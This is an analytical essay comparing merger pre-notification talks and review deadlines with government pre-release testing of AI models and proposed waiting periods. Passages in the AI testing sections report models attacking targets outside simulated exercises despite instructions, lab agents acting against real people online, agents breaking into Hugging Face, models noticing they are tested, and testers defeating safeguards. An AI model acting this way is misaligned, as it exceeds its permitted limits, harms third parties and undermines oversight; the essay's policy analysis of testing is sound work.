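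The figure of 65 was for 2023/24. O'Carroll (2026), in *UK merger control*, a set of slides by the CMA's senior director for mergers, gives averages for eleven years. These are some of them, in working days:

| Financial year | Talks before filing | Phase 1 review | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015/16 | 34 | 34 | 68 |
| 2017/18 | 28 | 34 | 62 |
| 2019/20 | 37 | 37 | 74 |
| 2020/21 | 57 | 35 | 92 |
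| 2022/23 | 71 | 38 | 109 |
| 2023/24 | 65 | 38 | 103 |
| 2024/25 | 71 | 36 | 107 |
| 2025/26 | 57 | 29 | 86 |

The talks more than doubled in length between 2017/18 and 2022/23, while Phase 1, which has a legal limit, hardly changed. Cook found the same pattern in Brussels. The 40-day target also looks less ambitious because the talks averaged less than that in every year up to 2019/20.

Britain's departure from the EU may explain some of the increase. From 2021 the CMA reviewed large international mergers that would previously have gone only to the European Commission, and O'Carroll counts 14 cases in 2021/22 that the Commission was examining at the same time. That number had halved by 2023/24, but the talks still averaged 65 days.

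### What starts and stops the count

The target applies to mergers whose first draft notice reached the CMA after 20 June 2025, according to the consultation document in which the CMA (2025) proposed the new procedure. Sending a draft does not start the count, though. Under the guidance that the CMA later adopted, the draft must first contain enough for officials to begin work, which means:

- a first answer to every question on the form that applies, covering all markets where the companies compete or supply each other;
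- all the supporting documents that the form asks for, including internal ones;
- contact details for customers, competitors and other outsiders;
- normally, permission to publish a web page about the case and to contact those outsiders.

The case team reviews the draft "promptly" and tells the companies once it is satisfied, but the guidance gives no number of days for this. Under the same guidance, the CMA typically accepts or rejects the final notice within five working days, and within ten at most.

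The count stops when the CMA begins its formal investigation. Companies can opt out of the target, for instance to keep pace with a review in another country or to leave more time for discussing remedies. In exceptional cases, the CMA can set the target aside if companies repeatedly miss deadlines or leave important information out of their answers. It excludes those cases when it measures its performance.

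The target does not bind the CMA. In its guidance, the CMA says only that it expects to finish within 40 working days "in most cases", and it decides when it has enough information to start. If it takes 60 days, the merger is not automatically approved, whereas it would be if the European Commission missed a Phase I deadline. The main consequence is embarrassment, because the CMA has to record the reason for the delay and report it.

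The British procedure makes the talks more visible. The CMA normally publishes the case page and invites comments when it accepts the draft, so outsiders can see roughly when the count of 40 working days began. It invited comments on Paramount's purchase of Warner from 13 April 2026. If the count started that day, it ended around 10 June. Outsiders could not be sure that the target applied, because the CMA normally keeps opt-outs private until it announces its Phase 1 decision.

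### A draft that takes six weeks to pass

Suppose a company contacts the CMA and sends its first draft on the same day. Officials reply that board papers are missing and that half the contact details don't work. The company sends more, officials find another gap, and they accept the draft after six weeks, or 30 working days. The remaining steps then run on schedule.

| Event | Working days since first contact | Working days on the CMA's count |
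|---|---|---|
| First contact and first draft | 0 | not started |
| CMA accepts the draft | 30 | 0 |
| Formal investigation begins | 70 | 40 |
| Clearance, if straightforward | 95 | – |

The CMA would report that it met its target, while the company would have spent 14 weeks getting to the formal review.

How much time the company saves depends on how the CMA counted in earlier years, which O'Carroll's slides don't explain. If the old average of 71 days ran from the first contact, the company saves one day. If it ran from a draft that officials already considered good enough, the company would previously have waited 30 days plus 71, so it saves more than six weeks.

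### The results so far

In the target's first year, the CMA met it in every case to which it applied. O'Carroll reports an average of 39 working days in those cases, compared with 71 for all cases the year before. Companies opted out twice, and the CMA disapplied the target once, after it learned on day 37 that a large batch of internal documents was still to come. That seems a fair reason to allow more time, but disapplying the target three days before the deadline also removed a likely failure from the statistics.

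An average of 39 days is surprisingly close to the limit. If no case took more than 40 days, it would take nine cases at the full 40 to offset one that took 30, so most cases must have finished in the last few days. The CMA's guidance says that officials will start the formal review as soon as they have enough information. It is more likely that officials and companies use the time they are given than that these mergers all happened to need about eight weeks. In the 2025 consultation, one respondent urged the CMA not to let meeting the target become more important than the target's purpose.

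These results probably come from a small number of cases. The average for all of 2025/26 was 57 days, because many of that year's mergers had begun under the old system. If those older cases still averaged 71 days, the cases under the target made up about 44% of the 32 Phase 1 decisions, or 14 cases. The law firm Macfarlanes, in its data review *The year in UK mergers*, expects the overall average to fall further as the older cases finish.

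Phase 1 became shorter at the same time, falling from an average of 36 working days to 29. This suggests that officials did not meet the target by starting formal reviews before they were ready, which would probably have made those reviews longer. In one case, however, the CMA rejected a notice as incomplete after the legal clock had started and then began the review again.

### Is there a new stage before the count?

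The CMA consulted on the new procedure in the summer of 2025 and received 24 responses, mostly from lawyers and other advisers. The CMA (2025) reports that some respondents feared a "phase zero", an additional stage before the official talks. They pointed out that the talks had always been informal, with papers going back and forth, and that giving them a formal start would leave some of this work out of the 40-day count. The law firm Freshfields also warned that the requirements for starting the count were demanding.

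Some respondents asked for a fixed period in which case teams must decide whether a draft is good enough. The CMA declined because case teams were already giving feedback readily and being pragmatic. It had been using the new procedure for about four months at that point. A limit of ten working days, like the one for the final notice, would have answered much of the criticism with few drawbacks.

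The CMA has better reasons for demanding a full draft. When companies sent documents in stages, late ones often raised new competition concerns, so officials had to ask more questions and contact more people. Officials also need contact details for customers and competitors so they can call them early and drop markets that look harmless. Preparing all this before the 40-day count starts may therefore save a company time overall.

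By April 2026 the CMA had evidence of delays that its 40-day target doesn't measure because they occur before the count starts. *Mergers charter* (2026), a CMA blog post on the first year of its new approach, reports companies' complaints that the start of the process can be time-consuming, with repeated and burdensome requests for information. It also describes "avoidable delays" in starting the count when companies leave out documents and case teams have to chase them. O'Carroll mentions such problems in "several cases". The CMA mostly blames the companies.

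This stage seems to differ from the long talks in Brussels. Under the guidance, officials will not normally meet the companies to learn about their business or request information from them until after accepting the draft. Officials may explain what the draft must contain, but discussion of the merger itself should wait. If case teams follow this, the uncounted weeks go mainly on paperwork rather than on deciding which concerns matter.

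Those decisions still come before the formal review, in the part of the process that the target does cover. When the oilfield company SLB bought ChampionX, the CMA considered more than ten ways the merger might harm competition and dropped most of them before Phase 1 began. Macfarlanes notes that in straightforward cases the published decision is now only six or seven pages long, which it considers less than ideal for transparency. A reader of such a decision would learn little about what officials had ruled out, or why.

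The target has probably shortened the total wait. The new stage would have to average more than six weeks to cancel out the fall from 71 days to 39, assuming the old figure already included that kind of delay. Companies also told the CMA in follow-up calls that the talks had become quicker. They may have been polite to an authority they expect to deal with again, but they probably wouldn't have said this if they were waiting as long as before.

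The CMA could settle the question by publishing, for each merger, the date of the first draft and the date it accepted a draft. It says in its guidance that its yearly data on outcomes will include figures on the length of the talks, but its *Annual merger investigation outcomes* page, as updated in June 2026, gives only the number of mergers and how they ended.

### Deals that never reach the count

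Many companies now avoid the whole procedure by sending the CMA a briefing paper that explains why their merger doesn't need an investigation. If officials agree, they reply that they have no further questions. O'Carroll counts 217 of these papers in 2025/26, the most so far, compared with 39 in 2017/18. Formal Phase 1 decisions fell to 32, the lowest number since the CMA began work in 2014.

This saves time when a merger is harmless, but outsiders see very little because the CMA does not publish its reply or reasons. The CMA can still call the merger in later, although according to Macfarlanes it did not do so after any such reply last year. Compass Lexecon (2026), an economic consultancy that advises on mergers, believes the CMA now lets through some deals it would once have called in, and warns it against enforcing too little.

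The change also makes the CMA's figures harder to compare with earlier ones, because the 2025/26 averages cover a different mix of mergers. Macfarlanes finds that only nine of the year's 32 Phase 1 cases began with the CMA calling in the deal, down from 26 of 41 the year before. A company that hoped to avoid a review probably has no draft ready when the CMA calls in the deal, so its talks may well take longer. Having fewer such companies could have lowered the average somewhat even without a target.

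## Pre-release testing by the British and American AI institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test AI models before release, but they usually see only what developers choose to give them. The CMA, by contrast, can call in a merger that it has only read about in the news. Like merger officials before a filing, both institutes deal with companies early and in confidence. But no formal review follows, because neither institute has the legal power to approve or forbid a release.

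### What the developers have agreed to

UK AISI is a research body within the British government. Its staff test the most advanced models for abilities that could help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making biological weapons. They also try to get past a model's safeguards, the measures meant to stop it from giving that kind of help. CAISI does similar work inside the US Commerce Department. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, CAISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025 without changing its main work much.

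Developers take part voluntarily. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have had agreements with the American institute, CAISI, since 2024. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements cover testing before and after a model's release, as well as joint research. Developers often provide a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the model can do. Experts from other agencies may join in, and some testing can take place in classified settings.

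CAISI's announcement mentions no minimum testing time, promise to publish results or power to delay a release. CAISI says the agreements are meant to support information-sharing, encourage "voluntary product improvements" and help the government understand what AI can do. The agreements may be more specific than the announcement.

The British arrangements look similar. AISI announced a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026, and describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary collaboration. In its summaries of these arrangements, AISI lists the subjects of the work but mentions no testing period or right to delay a release. The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them.

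Pre-notification talks are voluntary too, but the standstill obligation gives companies a reason to cooperate. No comparable duty backs the institutes' agreements, and nothing in them prevents a developer that dislikes the questions from releasing its model anyway.

CAISI's position is also unsettled. Tom's Hardware noted in May 2026 that the center still had no permanent legal standing and that its previous director had lost the job after four days amid White House concern about his ties to Anthropic. By November it had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A developer talking to CAISI may therefore not know whether it is dealing with a technical laboratory or the president's staff.

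### Which dates are public

To work out how long a test lasted, an outsider needs the dates when the institute first got the model and when it stopped testing. A dash in this table means the date does not appear in the institutes' announcements, OpenAI's documents or the press coverage.

| Model and tester | First access | End of testing | Release | Results published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded version (UK and US jointly) | – | – | 22 October 2024 | 19 November 2024 |
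| o1 (UK and US jointly) | – | – | 5 December 2024 | 18 December 2024 |
| ChatGPT Agent (CAISI) | before release | after release | July 2025 | 12 September 2025, by OpenAI |
| Biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 (UK AISI) | May 2025 | – | July and August 2025 | 12 September 2025, by OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 4.5, early version (UK AISI) | – | – | 24 November 2025 | 26 November 2025 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (UK AISI) | – | – | about April 2026 | between 23 March and 20 April 2026 |
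| GPT-5.6 (CAISI) | – | by early July 2026 | 26 June 2026 to about 20 customers, more widely in July | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (UK AISI) | – | still running follow-up tests at release | from 3 September 2026 | 3 September, by OpenAI; 28 September, by AISI |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (UK AISI) | – | – | mid-November 2026 | 1 December 2026 |

Some of these dates may appear in the institutes' full technical reports, so a dash doesn't prove that anyone is hiding something. Only one of the nine tests has a starting date, which gives just the month and comes from BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), a summary of a post by OpenAI. None has an exact end date. Outsiders who measure pre-notification talks can at least use the day the companies announced their deal, but developers rarely announce a model months before they release it.

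The institutes called their two joint tests of late 2024 "pre-deployment" evaluations, but published the results 28 days after the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 13 days after that of o1. AISI's later reports on Opus 4.5 and the two Astra models also came out between two days and about three and a half weeks after release. The order is less clear for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that worried officials because it was so good at finding software flaws. The report appears on AISI's list between posts of 23 March and 20 April, but the list doesn't show whether AISI had the model before Anthropic announced it.

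The gap mattered for GPT-6 Astra because AISI's findings were serious. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, summarizes them. In simulated security exercises, the model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more clearly. AISI published its own report 25 days later. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives that report's main figure as 29.2% of runs. The two figures may come from different versions of the test, especially as AISI was still experimenting when OpenAI published the card. But for more than three weeks after the rollout began, the public had only the developer's account of the government's findings, and that account gave the lower figure.

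AISI can publish exact dates when it wants to, as it did for an accident in its own laboratory in which AI agents under test acted against real people and organisations on the internet. According to its technical paper, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, this happened from 25 to 28 July 2026, and AISI found 19 such cases in 122 attempts. AISI presumably keeps equally good records of its pre-release tests.

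There is a reasonable motive for keeping those dates private at first. If competitors knew that AISI had received a model on 1 June, they could guess when the developer would launch it. That information loses most of its value on release day, so AISI could publish the date of first access then.

### How long testers get

The most exact figure for testing time comes from a private tester, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. OpenAI gave it three days with a nearly finished version of Astra. For two of those days, Apollo could run large numbers of tests and read the reasoning the model writes before it answers. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model either way, because the model often noticed that it was being tested and the time was limited.

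Three days is very short for testing a model that can work on one task for days. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a later AISI test in which GPT-6 Astra had to break into a simulated company network. Its median run took 42.6 hours. If Apollo had run that test one attempt at a time, it could have finished one attempt in three days and started a second. Testers can run many copies at once if the developer gives them the capacity, but they also need time to read the results and design a better test. AISI has also found that models score higher when testers allow them more computing power, so a hurried test will tend to underestimate what a model can do.

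UK AISI may have had much longer than Apollo. Its work on OpenAI's biological safeguards started in May 2025, and GPT-5 came out on 7 August. If testing continued until then, it lasted roughly 10 to 14 weeks, with meetings about once a week. In Cook's figures, the average wait before filing an ordinary merger is about as long. The method also resembles pre-notification talks, because the testers report a weakness, the company changes something and the testers try again. But these weeks covered the safeguards of two products, so they don't show how long AISI had with the final version of GPT-5.

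The Astra system card contains the clearest sign of time pressure on a government tester. On the day OpenAI began releasing the model, AISI was still running experiments to find out whether the model attacked outside targets only when it had correctly guessed that they were simulated. If so, the results would be much weaker evidence that it might attack real companies.

A merger official with an equally important question could ask for another draft or, after filing, recommend Phase II. AISI was testing under a voluntary arrangement and could do neither. OpenAI set the date, and AISI's unfinished work was reported in a paragraph of the system card. In this case the pressure was on the tester to keep up with the company, the opposite of what happens in mergers.

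A short delay might not have helped, however. When AISI published its report on 28 September, after nearly four more weeks, it still named the model's awareness of being in a simulation as the main limitation. Some questions about AI models may have no reliable test yet, so a rule that made every developer wait for a final answer could keep models off the market indefinitely.

Like a case team in Phase I, AISI loses its chance if time runs out, so it also benefits from starting early. Companies let the Commission start early because they fear it will declare their notification incomplete, while AISI has to persuade the developer.

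### When OpenAI waited for Washington

Until the summer of 2026, the US government's involvement in AI releases had mostly meant testing. On 26 June, OpenAI announced that it was delaying the full launch of GPT-5.6 because the government had asked it to, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*. OpenAI could supply the model only to a small group of customers, each of whom the administration had approved. Gorge News Center's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) puts their number at about 20.

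In early July, Axios reported that the Commerce Department had approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6 after further tests by CAISI. OpenAI had sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Business Standard's *OpenAI gets US govt's approval for broad rollout of advanced GPT-5.6 model* notes that Reuters could not immediately verify this account, which came from one unnamed person. If the account is right, the wait lasted about a week and a half.

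OpenAI's participation was voluntary, but it had seen what could happen to a developer the government distrusted, and any developer planning a launch that month would have found the request hard to refuse. TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* reports that on 12 June, two weeks earlier, the government had ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic, which had released them only days before, switched them off for everyone. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions less than three weeks after imposing them. OpenAI said only that cooperating was the best route to a wider release, and that this kind of process should not become permanent.

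GPT-5.6 therefore shows that testers don't always have to hurry. The company waited while officials asked questions, and it had a strong reason to satisfy them even though the process was voluntary. This is very close to pre-notification. CAISI probably didn't get this influence from its agreement, since the public description of the agreements doesn't mention delay. It had influence because the government had just shown it could take a rival's models off the market.

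The review differed from merger control in two important ways. OpenAI could sell the model to some customers during the review, while a merging company can't complete its deal during one. But the merging company eventually gets a formal decision that it or a competitor can challenge in court. For GPT-5.6, the public got a press report about an approval, with no official account of what CAISI had tested or why the Commerce Department was satisfied. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that the administration was deciding company by company who could use the model, without any law or process. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported extensive testing but objected to "the government picking the customers".

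The rules were also secret. An executive order in June had asked for a voluntary system in which developers would give the government early access to their most advanced models. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House had finished the framework by 3 August but had not disclosed the document, the measures that testers would use or the starting date. On 10 September, a week after OpenAI had begun releasing Astra, the framework was still unpublished, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The talks before an EU merger filing are confidential, but DG Competition publishes its guidance on how they should work. For at least several weeks, outsiders could not compare the American tests with the framework meant to govern them.

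### Did the findings change anything?

A government changed the timing of GPT-5.6's release, but the case does not show that a test result did. OpenAI had already agreed to the delay when the additional tests began, and nobody has published a finding that led to a change in the model.

The best-documented fix happened after a release. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate websites and software for its user. The flaws could have let a skilled attacker take over a session and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI staff at first thought the flaws were harmless, but further work showed how an attacker could combine them with a trick that misleads the AI. According to BrainAI Pro, OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

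This was a good result, and OpenAI presents it as evidence that voluntary cooperation works. But CAISI used its early access mainly to learn how the system was built, and then attacked the version that was already public. Customers had therefore been using a product with these flaws. The case supports giving testers continued access after release at least as much as it supports testing before release.

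For Astra, OpenAI added a system that monitors whether the model is acting outside its instructions and can pause a conversation. This addresses the kind of behaviour AISI found. However, OpenAI says its internal use of the model shaped the new safeguards, and it had already tightened its controls after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. AISI designed its test around similar recent incidents, so the two organisations may simply have been responding to the same events.

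The link between testing and release is also uncertain for GPT-6.2 Astra. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini*, a Turkish news report, says that OpenAI put the model on sale two weeks before AISI published its results. AISI had expected its new network test to challenge models for months, but GPT-6.2 Astra passed at the first attempt. OpenAI replied that AISI had examined a pre-release version, and that the public version had stronger safeguards and required additional checks before customers could get wider access. The British cyber security authority also stressed that the tested models lacked the public version's protections.

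That reply is fair, but it exposes a weakness of early testing. A developer can keep training a model or change its safeguards after the testers have finished. It can then answer bad results by pointing out that customers have a different version, and customers can't be sure that good results still apply. By contrast, the final Form CO in a merger records which deal the Commission is reviewing, and the companies are responsible for its accuracy.

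None of these cases shows an institute's findings stopping or postponing a release. Secrecy could partly explain this. If AISI found a problem and the developer spent two more weeks fixing it, outsiders might never know the launch had been delayed. CAISI reported in May 2026 that its more than 40 evaluations included advanced models that were still unreleased. Most were probably awaiting launch, but a developer may have abandoned one because of what CAISI found. CAISI did not name the models, so outsiders cannot check whether this happened.

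### Why developers and testers prefer to keep it informal

The main argument for informality is that it gives testers early access. A developer that expects a public verdict or a long compulsory wait has a reason to show the government as little as possible until the model is finished. If it expects private advice, it can share an early version while changes are still easy to make. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, made this case in the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, arguing that AISI can help developers find and fix weaknesses before many people use a system.

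Some evidence suggests that safeguards have improved. AISI found that the time its experts needed to find a general method for getting round a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, about a 40-fold increase. It could still get past the protections of every system it tested. It is hard to know how much the testing contributed to the improvement, because developers also had their own reasons to improve their safeguards and hired private testers to help.

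Testers also get unusually deep access. Merger officials rely heavily on what companies tell them, which is how they missed Facebook's false statement about matching accounts. AISI and CAISI can run the model and see what it does, often with its safeguards switched off. A developer could hardly allow this if the results were immediately public, because a detailed account of how to defeat a safeguard would help attackers, and the model itself is one of the company's most valuable secrets.

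These are good reasons to keep methods and unfixed flaws confidential, but not to withhold when AISI received a model, which version it was, how long the testing lasted and whether the testers thought they had enough time. OpenAI published almost exactly this information about Apollo's testing without revealing secret methods. Readers could see that Apollo's reassuring numbers deserved little weight, but they can't judge how much weight AISI's deserve.

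If a system card names a government institute but doesn't say how long it tested the model or which version it had, readers may overestimate the testing. "UK AISI tested this model" could describe three months of work on the final version or a few days with an early one. A developer has little reason to correct readers who assume the more thorough testing.

### The promises of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he committed his company to having independent evaluators embedded in it. The news agency ANI reported that Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Embedded evaluators could follow a model through its training instead of having to learn everything about it in the last days before launch. This could ease the time pressure more than any change to the institutes' agreements has so far, if the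 evaluators see the important versions and may publish what they find. They still could not postpone a release without the company's agreement.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. An auditor could check whether testers received the access the company promised. But the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so a company that cut a test short to meet its launch date would face no legal penalty under it.

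## Legal deadlines and proposed waiting periods for AI releases

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, includes binding rules for the most advanced AI models, which have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The European Commission enforces these rules, as it does the merger rules. They set several deadlines for developers, but none requires a developer to wait for the Commission's answer before releasing a model. In the United States, a Senate bill and an executive order come closer to a waiting period. The bill would make cooperation with government testers a condition of release, and the order asks developers for up to 30 days.

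### What the AI Act requires before a release

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which roughly means they are capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a developer must notify the Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after its model crosses the threshold or the developer learns that it will.

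The notice can come very early, because developers reserve computing power long before they use it. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on the Act, tells developers to estimate the total computing power they will use before the main training run begins, and to notify it within two weeks if the estimate is above the threshold. The Commission may therefore learn of a model before there is anything to test.

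The notice is much shorter than a Form CO. The developer estimates the computing power to two significant figures and explains how it made the estimate. It needs to send much more only if it argues that its model crosses the threshold but poses no systemic risk. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission to answer such arguments. The developer doesn't have to hold the model back in the meantime, but it must meet all the duties for models with systemic risk until the Commission agrees with it. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the developer a draft decision, hear its reply and give it access to the Commission's file. Merging companies don't have these rights during pre-notification talks.

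The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) contains more dates. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting. Signing the Code is voluntary, but developers that follow it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. The two main documents it asks for are a framework, which describes how the company judges and reduces risks in general, and a Model Report on each model.

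Suppose a developer finishes its estimate on Monday 1 March 2027, sees that its next model will cross the threshold, and plans to release it on Friday 1 October. If it uses all the time it has at each step, the dates are:

| Latest date in 2027 | What the developer must do | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 15 March | Notify the Commission | Two weeks after learning that the model will cross the threshold |
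| 12 April | Complete its framework | Four weeks after the notice, and at least two weeks before release |
| 19 April | Give the AI Office the framework | Five business days after completing it |
| 1 October | Give the AI Office the Model Report | By the time of release |
| 22 October | Give it the full Model Report, if it sent an interim one | Up to 15 business days late |

The Model Report explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable. The developer can submit it on the day of release, so customers may start using the model before officials have finished reading the report. The developer can submit the full report three weeks later if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and has an interim report with the main reasons.

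The rule closest to a hold period requires the framework to be ready two weeks before release. A company new to the market and in a hurry might have to wait because of it. But the framework doesn't need the AI Office's approval, and since the developer has five business days to hand it over, officials may see it only a week before the release.

Under the Code, the developer decides whether the risks are acceptable and promises not to go ahead if they aren't. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to demand information, test a model, ask for changes or a recall, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

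### Why a developer might still talk to the AI Office early

In the guidelines, the European Commission encourages "close informal cooperation" while a model is still in training, to make compliance easier and "ensure timely market placement". DG Competition makes a similar case for pre-notification talks, but AI developers are under less pressure to take part. They can skip the talks and still release a model on the planned day, whereas a merging company that skips them risks a declaration of incompleteness, which would delay its deal.

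A company that releases a model without first consulting officials takes a risk, because officials who learn of a problem afterwards can fine it or ask it to withdraw a product that people already use. Under the guidelines, developers that don't follow the Code can also expect more requests for information and for access to their models. A sensible developer might therefore ask an official in June whether its tests look adequate, and stop worrying if the answer is yes, without the public knowing about the conversation.

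The AI Office will at least have a better record of testing than outsiders have of the British and American tests. The Model Report it receives must describe the access and resources that the developer gave outside testers, which is much of what the published accounts of those tests leave out. But the Code asks developers to publish only summaries of the report, and only "as necessary".

### The Senate bill: a ban without a clock

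U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025. The bill covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. The Department of Energy would set up a testing program within 90 days of the bill becoming law. Developers would have to take part and hand over, on request, any material needed for the program, which could include code, training data and the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training). A developer that didn't comply could not deploy its system and would owe at least $1 million for each day of violation.

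The bill has no review period and does not require an official to approve a release. Officials would decide what to request from a developer, but there is no formal test of whether the developer's file is complete.

This leaves it unclear how long a developer would have to wait. The ban applies only to developers that fail to participate in the program or to supply what officials request, so a company might join, hand over everything, and release its model the next day. Or officials might keep asking for more and insist that a company hasn't "participated" until the tests are over, which could delay release indefinitely. The first reading fits the text better, since the bill requires the program to give developers a report on their results but doesn't make release depend on it.

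Still, few companies would want to risk $1 million a day on that reading. Most would probably email the department informally to ask whether they could go ahead. An official's reply could then determine the release date, much as a case team's comments on a draft merger filing influence when companies submit the final version.

In June 2026, LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* page listed no action on the bill since its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. If Congress passed the bill, the Secretary of Energy would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including licensing requirements. That system might set a legal deadline for reviewing releases.

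### The 30 days in the executive order

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 specifies a number of days but does not ban releases. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* explains that a developer may submit a model to the government for evaluation. If officials designate it a "covered frontier model", the government gets access for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to other "trusted partners", organisations that receive the model early, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The general public may have to wait longer, because the 30 days come before this limited release.

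The designation depends on a secret benchmark that measures how well the model can carry out cyberattacks. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, the National Security Agency sets the threshold in consultation with other officials. Running the benchmark is a form of testing that takes place before the 30 days begin. Neither Mondaq nor Tom's Hardware mentions a time limit for it. The detailed framework may set one, but CBS News found in September that it was still unpublished.

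The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval, and a developer that declines to take part can release its model without waiting. For those that do take part, "up to 30 days" is a maximum, so testers who get only ten days have no obvious ground for complaint. When the time runs out, the developer can release the model even if the tests are unfinished.

Earlier versions of the order were stricter. Tom's Hardware reports that an early, unsigned draft would have made the review mandatory, and that a later one allowed 90 days. In a paper published alongside the signing, OpenAI asked for a binding requirement that CAISI test the most powerful models before release. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* suggests that business interests played a part in this request, because compulsory reviews would favour large, well-funded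 companies. The article doesn't say how long the proposed tests would last or what would determine when they start.

The merger rules settle these questions, while the American plans mostly leave them open:

| | What starts the period | Who decides that the file is complete | What happens when time runs out | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU merger, Phase I | A complete notification | The Commission | The merger counts as approved | In force |
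| Senate bill | No period | No formal test, but officials choose what to request | No rule | In committee in June 2026 |
| Executive order | Access after designation, it seems | No completeness test described, but officials decide on designation | The developer can proceed | Signed, voluntary |

### An invented example: 70 days of testing and a 30-day limit

The following example and its numbers are invented. A law forbids a developer to release a model for 30 days while a government institute tests it. After that, the developer may release the model unless the institute objects. The testers need 70 days to examine a new model properly, and the developer is willing to give them access before the formal review starts.

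If the clock starts when the testers accept the developer's file as complete, they can get all 70 days. They receive the model, work on it informally for 40 days, accept the file, and finish during the 30 days the law allows. The informal period has to last at least 40 days, and may be longer because the developer may need to repair its file and cautious testers will want some time to spare. The testers can do this honestly, because they really will have unanswered questions for most of those 40 days.

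If the time limit runs from when testers first get the model, they reach it on day 30 with 43% of the work done. They can drop the less important tests and stop then, object to the release if unfinished testing is a legal reason to do so, or let the model be released partly tested.

| | Clock starts when testers accept the file | Clock starts when testers get the model |
|---|---|---|
| Testers get the model | Day 0 | Day 0 |
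| Clock starts | Day 40 | Day 0 |
| Release, if nobody objects | Day 70 | Day 30 |
| Share of testing done by then | 100% | 43% |
| Official length of the review | 30 days | 30 days |

Anyone reading the official record would see a 30-day review in both cases.

Starting the clock when testers get access to the model doesn't remove all the early talks. Suppose that 20 of the 70 days are spent reading documents, interviewing engineers and designing tests, none of which requires the model. The developer and the testers could do this before the clock starts, but they would still have to fit the other 50 days of work into 30 days.

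The law would also have to define which version of the model counts. In the guidelines, the European Commission treats everything from the start of the main training run onwards as the same model. That makes sense for duties that continue throughout a model's life, but it would work poorly for a review period, because a developer could hand over a half-trained version in March and the 30 days would be over before the finished one existed. If only the finished version counted, the testers could spend 40 days on a nearly finished one first, and the review would again begin long before its official start date.

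### When a deadline pushes review into earlier talks

In general, if testers need *T* days and the law gives them *L*, the missing *T* − *L* days must come before the clock starts or they won't happen before release. For the work to move into earlier talks, five things have to be true:

- The testers need more time than the law allows, and can't close the gap with more staff or computers.
- The testers or the developer can delay the start of the clock.
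- The testers can do useful work before it starts, which usually means having some version of the model.
- Missing the deadline costs the testers something, such as the chance to stop a release, and they can't easily extend it.
- The developer loses more by refusing early talks than by agreeing to them.

Difficult EU mergers meet all five, mainly because of the completeness rule, deemed clearance and the standstill obligation.

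The AI Act doesn't meet the fourth condition, because the Commission has no deadline. Any long informal talks under the Act would have other causes, such as fear of a fine. The Senate bill has no deadline either. The executive order has a stage with no time limit before the 30-day period begins. Extra testing would naturally go there, but a developer who refuses faces no legal consequence.

In practice, a company that refuses a voluntary request may lose something. The government helps to choose the trusted partners, and Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a think tank, warned that officials could use such powers against companies in conflict with the administration. The delay of GPT-5.6, later in the same month as the order, also showed that voluntary requests can be hard to refuse.

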